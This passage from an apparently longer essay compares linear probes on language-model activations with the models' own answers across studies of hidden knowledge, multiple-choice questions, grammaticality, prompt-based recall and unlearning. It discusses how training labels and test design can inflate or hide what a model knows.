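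Gekhman and colleagues removed test questions from the training data. For questions about marriage, they also removed anyone from the training questions who appeared as an answer in the test, and vice versa, so the probe could not learn a couple from one partner and be tested on the other. They trained the probe only on questions that the model answered correctly, and the incorrect answers came from the model itself. Invented answers might have taught the probe to detect answers that the model assigns low probability. Halving the number of training questions made little difference, so the probe probably had enough labels.

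K depends only on the order of the answers, which removes another possible advantage of the probe. Labels often help a classifier set the cut-off between "true" and "false", but a better cut-off does not raise K. For the same reason, recalibrating the model's own scores would not change their K.

These precautions make it unlikely that the probe learned the tested facts from its labels. It could still have learned what correct answers tend to look like, such as whether they are usually full company names or brand names. A classifier trained on the text of the same questions and answers, without the activations, would measure how well such patterns alone predict correctness. Also, hidden knowledge is defined as exceeding every external score, but the experiment tested only three. A classifier trained on the probe's labels to combine those three would also count as an external score, and it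 might do better than any of them alone.

*Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a fair comparison because its models saw a few labels. The task was to decide whether a user's request needs information from an outside source, whether that information needs processing, and whether the request changes anything in the outside world. An answer counted as correct only if all three parts were right. The models saw an explanation of the categories and four labelled examples. The probes learned from 1,600 labelled examples, as did a classifier that used only short sequences of words and characters.

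| Model | Own answer, 4 labels | Text classifier, 1,600 labels | Probe, 1,600 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.5% | 86.0% | 94.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.0% | 86.0% | 94.0% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 59.7% | 86.0% | 92.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 54.4% | 86.0% | 92.5% |

The probes are 25 to 38 points more accurate than the models' own answers. The text classifier, which has no access to the models, closes 65% to 83% of that gap, so only the remaining 7 to 9 points require information from the activations. The probes do detect more than wording, since they beat the best text classifier by 20 to 24 points on requests written to mislead, but most of the original gap could come from the probes having more labels.

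The gap also varied by property. In Llama, it was 1.2 points for whether a request changes the outside world and 18.5 points for whether it requires outside information. The second property depends on a convention about what a model can be expected to remember, which is easier to learn from 1,600 examples than from four.

Choo and colleagues acknowledge that the probes and the models had different kinds of access, and that other prompts or training might get the models to express the same labels. The simplest way to give the probe and the model the same labelled examples would be to fit the probe to only the model's four. Training the model briefly on all 1,600 would also work, but it would change the model under test.

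These four models rank in almost the same order by probe accuracy as by the accuracy of their own answers, with Qwen and Mistral tied on the probe. But answer accuracy varies by 15 points across the models and probe accuracy by only about 2, so someone who saw only the probe scores would conclude that the models were nearly equal at this task.

### Multiple-choice questions

In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2026) trained linear probes to predict the correct option from a model's activations just before it answers. The table shows their results for TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, with four options per question.

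| Model | Own answers | Probe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 71.6% | 85.8% | 14.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.8% | 80.1% | 21.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.7% | 76.3% | 19.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 56.5% | 78.7% | 22.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 40.7% | 69.5% | 28.8 |

Only Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B swap places in the ranking, and the accuracy of their own answers differs by just 0.2 points. The range across models is again narrower for probe accuracy, at 16 points instead of 31. Probes improve on the models' own answers most for the weakest model and least for the strongest.

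The gap between the probe's accuracy and the model's own depends heavily on the subject. Park and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on five benchmarks of factual knowledge. On four of them, the probe's accuracy ranged from 0.6 points below the model's own to 0.2 points above it. On the fifth, which covers the humanities, the probe was about 3 points more accurate. It was 2.5 to 5.5 points more accurate on reasoning and up to 29.3 points more accurate on tests of truthfulness and social bias.

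This pattern fits the objection about labels. A probe can't learn the answer to a new chemistry question from labelled examples, and the probes gained almost nothing on such questions. A general rule helps a great deal on BBQ, the test of social bias, because the correct choice for about half of its questions is "undetermined", as the text doesn't give enough information. Llama made that choice for 13% to 27% of the questions and its probe for 38% to 51%. The probe may simply have learned from the labels how often that choice is correct. Park and colleagues suggest instead that the models represent the correct answer internally, but a bias toward definite answers overrides it. Both explanations could be partly right, and giving the model a few solved examples would help distinguish between them.

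The near-zero gaps on factual benchmarks don't contradict the results from *Inside-Out*, which used questions about much more obscure facts. The models answered only about a fifth of those questions correctly.

### Grammaticality

Researchers can test a language model's grasp of grammar without asking it questions, because the model gives every sentence a probability. Given a pair such as "These dogs like to jump" and "These dogs likes to jump", the model counts as correct if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Li and Kim scored their grammaticality probes in the same way, by checking whether the probe rated the grammatical sentence higher. They fitted the probes to example sentences from linguistics papers and a textbook, and tested them on 67 sets of pairs from a different benchmark.

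Across the 25 models, the probe's score minus the score from probabilities ranged from −13.4 to +6.9 points. Probes scored much lower than probabilities in small models, but matched or exceeded them in large ones. The difference in scores had a correlation of 0.79 with the logarithm of model size.

The probes used 1,600 labelled sentences and the models' own probabilities used none, yet the probes were clearly less accurate in the small models. The labels may account for some of the probes' lead in the largest models. But the number of labels can't explain why the difference grows with model size, because it was the same for every model.

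Probe scores rise more steeply with model size than probability-based scores do, so comparing models by probe score exaggerates the advantage of large models over small ones in grammatical behaviour. This is the opposite of the effect on TruthfulQA.

The probes might have been detecting how probable a sentence is, in which case they would not be a separate measure. To check, Li and Kim fitted probes to improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. Average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model. They also removed from each probe's direction the part it shared with directions for properties such as plausibility and truth, and the probes still succeeded about as often. When they instead removed the part shared with other grammaticality probes, accuracy fell to about chance.

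Averages over all 67 sets don't show the large differences between constructions. For some constructions, the probe did better than the probabilities in nearly every model, and for others it did worse in nearly every model. A different mixture of constructions could therefore change which measure scores higher on average. Li and Kim recommend treating the two as complementary, and conclude that grammatical information in the activations doesn't always reach the model's output probabilities.

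### Correct answers inside wrong outputs

If the answer changes with every prompt, a probe can't learn it in advance. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) used prompts that assign a word to a name, continue with filler text and a competing assignment, and then ask for the word assigned first. There were about 50 possible words, so guessing would score about 2%.

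With 256 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B answered correctly in 20% of trials. In the trials where it chose a wrong word from the list, a linear probe on its last layer identified the right one 74% of the time. With 512 tokens, the model got no trials right and the probe's accuracy fell to 39%. These results are better evidence of unexpressed information than a test of fixed facts, because the probe can't learn from its training labels which word a new prompt will use. In a related test with 1,024 tokens, repeating the assignment every 128 tokens raised the model's score from 0 to 399 out of 400, so it could do the task when the information was nearby. Karim and colleagues' probe scores are all for Qwen2.5-3B, so they can't show how probes would rank several models.

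Information about the prompt can be easy to decode even if the model has learned little. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences and added a vector to its activations for one of them. They then asked the model to identify that sentence, and trained a linear probe to identify it from the activations at the point where the model answers. Random guessing would be correct 11.1% of the time.

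After 8.4 billion tokens of training, the probe was 98.3% accurate and the model's answers were at chance. For the finished base model, the probe was 99.1% accurate and the answers were 89.6% accurate. The two versions therefore differ by 0.8 points in probe accuracy and by 78 points in answer accuracy. The early version probably couldn't yet follow the question, which the probe doesn't need to do. The probe was also trained on 288 labelled trials, while the model was given no examples. Even before the model had any training, the probe scored 37.2%, compared with 11.3% for shuffled labels.

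The accuracy of the model's answers also depends on how the model is tested. When Rubin and colleagues added the vector at layer 6 instead of layer 0, the finished model's accuracy dropped from 89.6% to 37.7%. So when a probe disagrees with the model's behaviour, the cause may be an unfavourable test of behaviour or a fault in the probe.

### When a low score hides knowledge

So far the probe has mostly scored higher than the model's answers, but it can also score lower. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested three sizes of OLMo 2, whose training data is public, on multiple-choice questions about academic facts that appear in that data. They also measured how well a linear probe could separate correct from incorrect answers. The table also includes results for SAPLMA, a second classifier of activations, and the linear probe's score when the prompt included five solved examples.

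| Model | Own answers | Linear probe | SAPLMA | Linear probe, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 75.5% | 80.2 | 75.7 | 75.4 |
| 13B | 79.8% | 76.2 | 83.0 | 80.9 |
| 32B | 83.0% | 71.3 | 82.6 | 75.4 |

The models' answers improve with size, but their linear probe scores in the third column fall, exactly reversing their order. The probe measures how easily correct answers can be told from incorrect ones, and a model can get more questions right while its remaining mistakes become harder to detect. The 32B model's low score therefore doesn't show that it knows the least. The reversal also disappears with SAPLMA or with five examples in the prompt.

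The same caution applies to the paper's main evidence of unexpressed knowledge. For facts about things the training data mentions only once, the 7B model answered 54% of questions correctly, while the linear probe scored 84. Ye and colleagues interpret this gap as knowledge the model fails to retrieve, but warn that absolute values are not comparable across their measures. Guessing would get 25% of the questions right, and recognising that an answer is wrong doesn't require knowing the right one.

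Probe accuracy can lead to a more serious error after unlearning, which is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model, such as how to make a weapon. In some cases, probes on a model after unlearning have done little better than guessing, but a short round of additional training has brought the answers back. If that training included none of the tested facts, the facts must have remained in the model's weights.

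Probes can miss information that a model still stores, because probes read activations, which are only what the weights produce for a particular input. Unlearning can change the activations for a question while leaving much of the information in the weights. The model's answers are wrong too, so both measures would rank it level with a model that had never learned the facts. Training both models on the same few examples about other facts, and then testing them on the original facts, could show the difference.

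Milder mismatches between a model's probe results and its answers can occur without unlearning. In the small models that Li and Kim tested, the probes missed grammatical distinctions that the models' probabilities reflected. In the word-assignment task, a probe on Qwen2.5-3B's middle layer scored 8%, while one on the last layer scored 74%. Model A's probe score of 88% could be low for similar reasons. If A answers more than 88% of the same true-or-false questions correctly, its probe is missing something that A can express.
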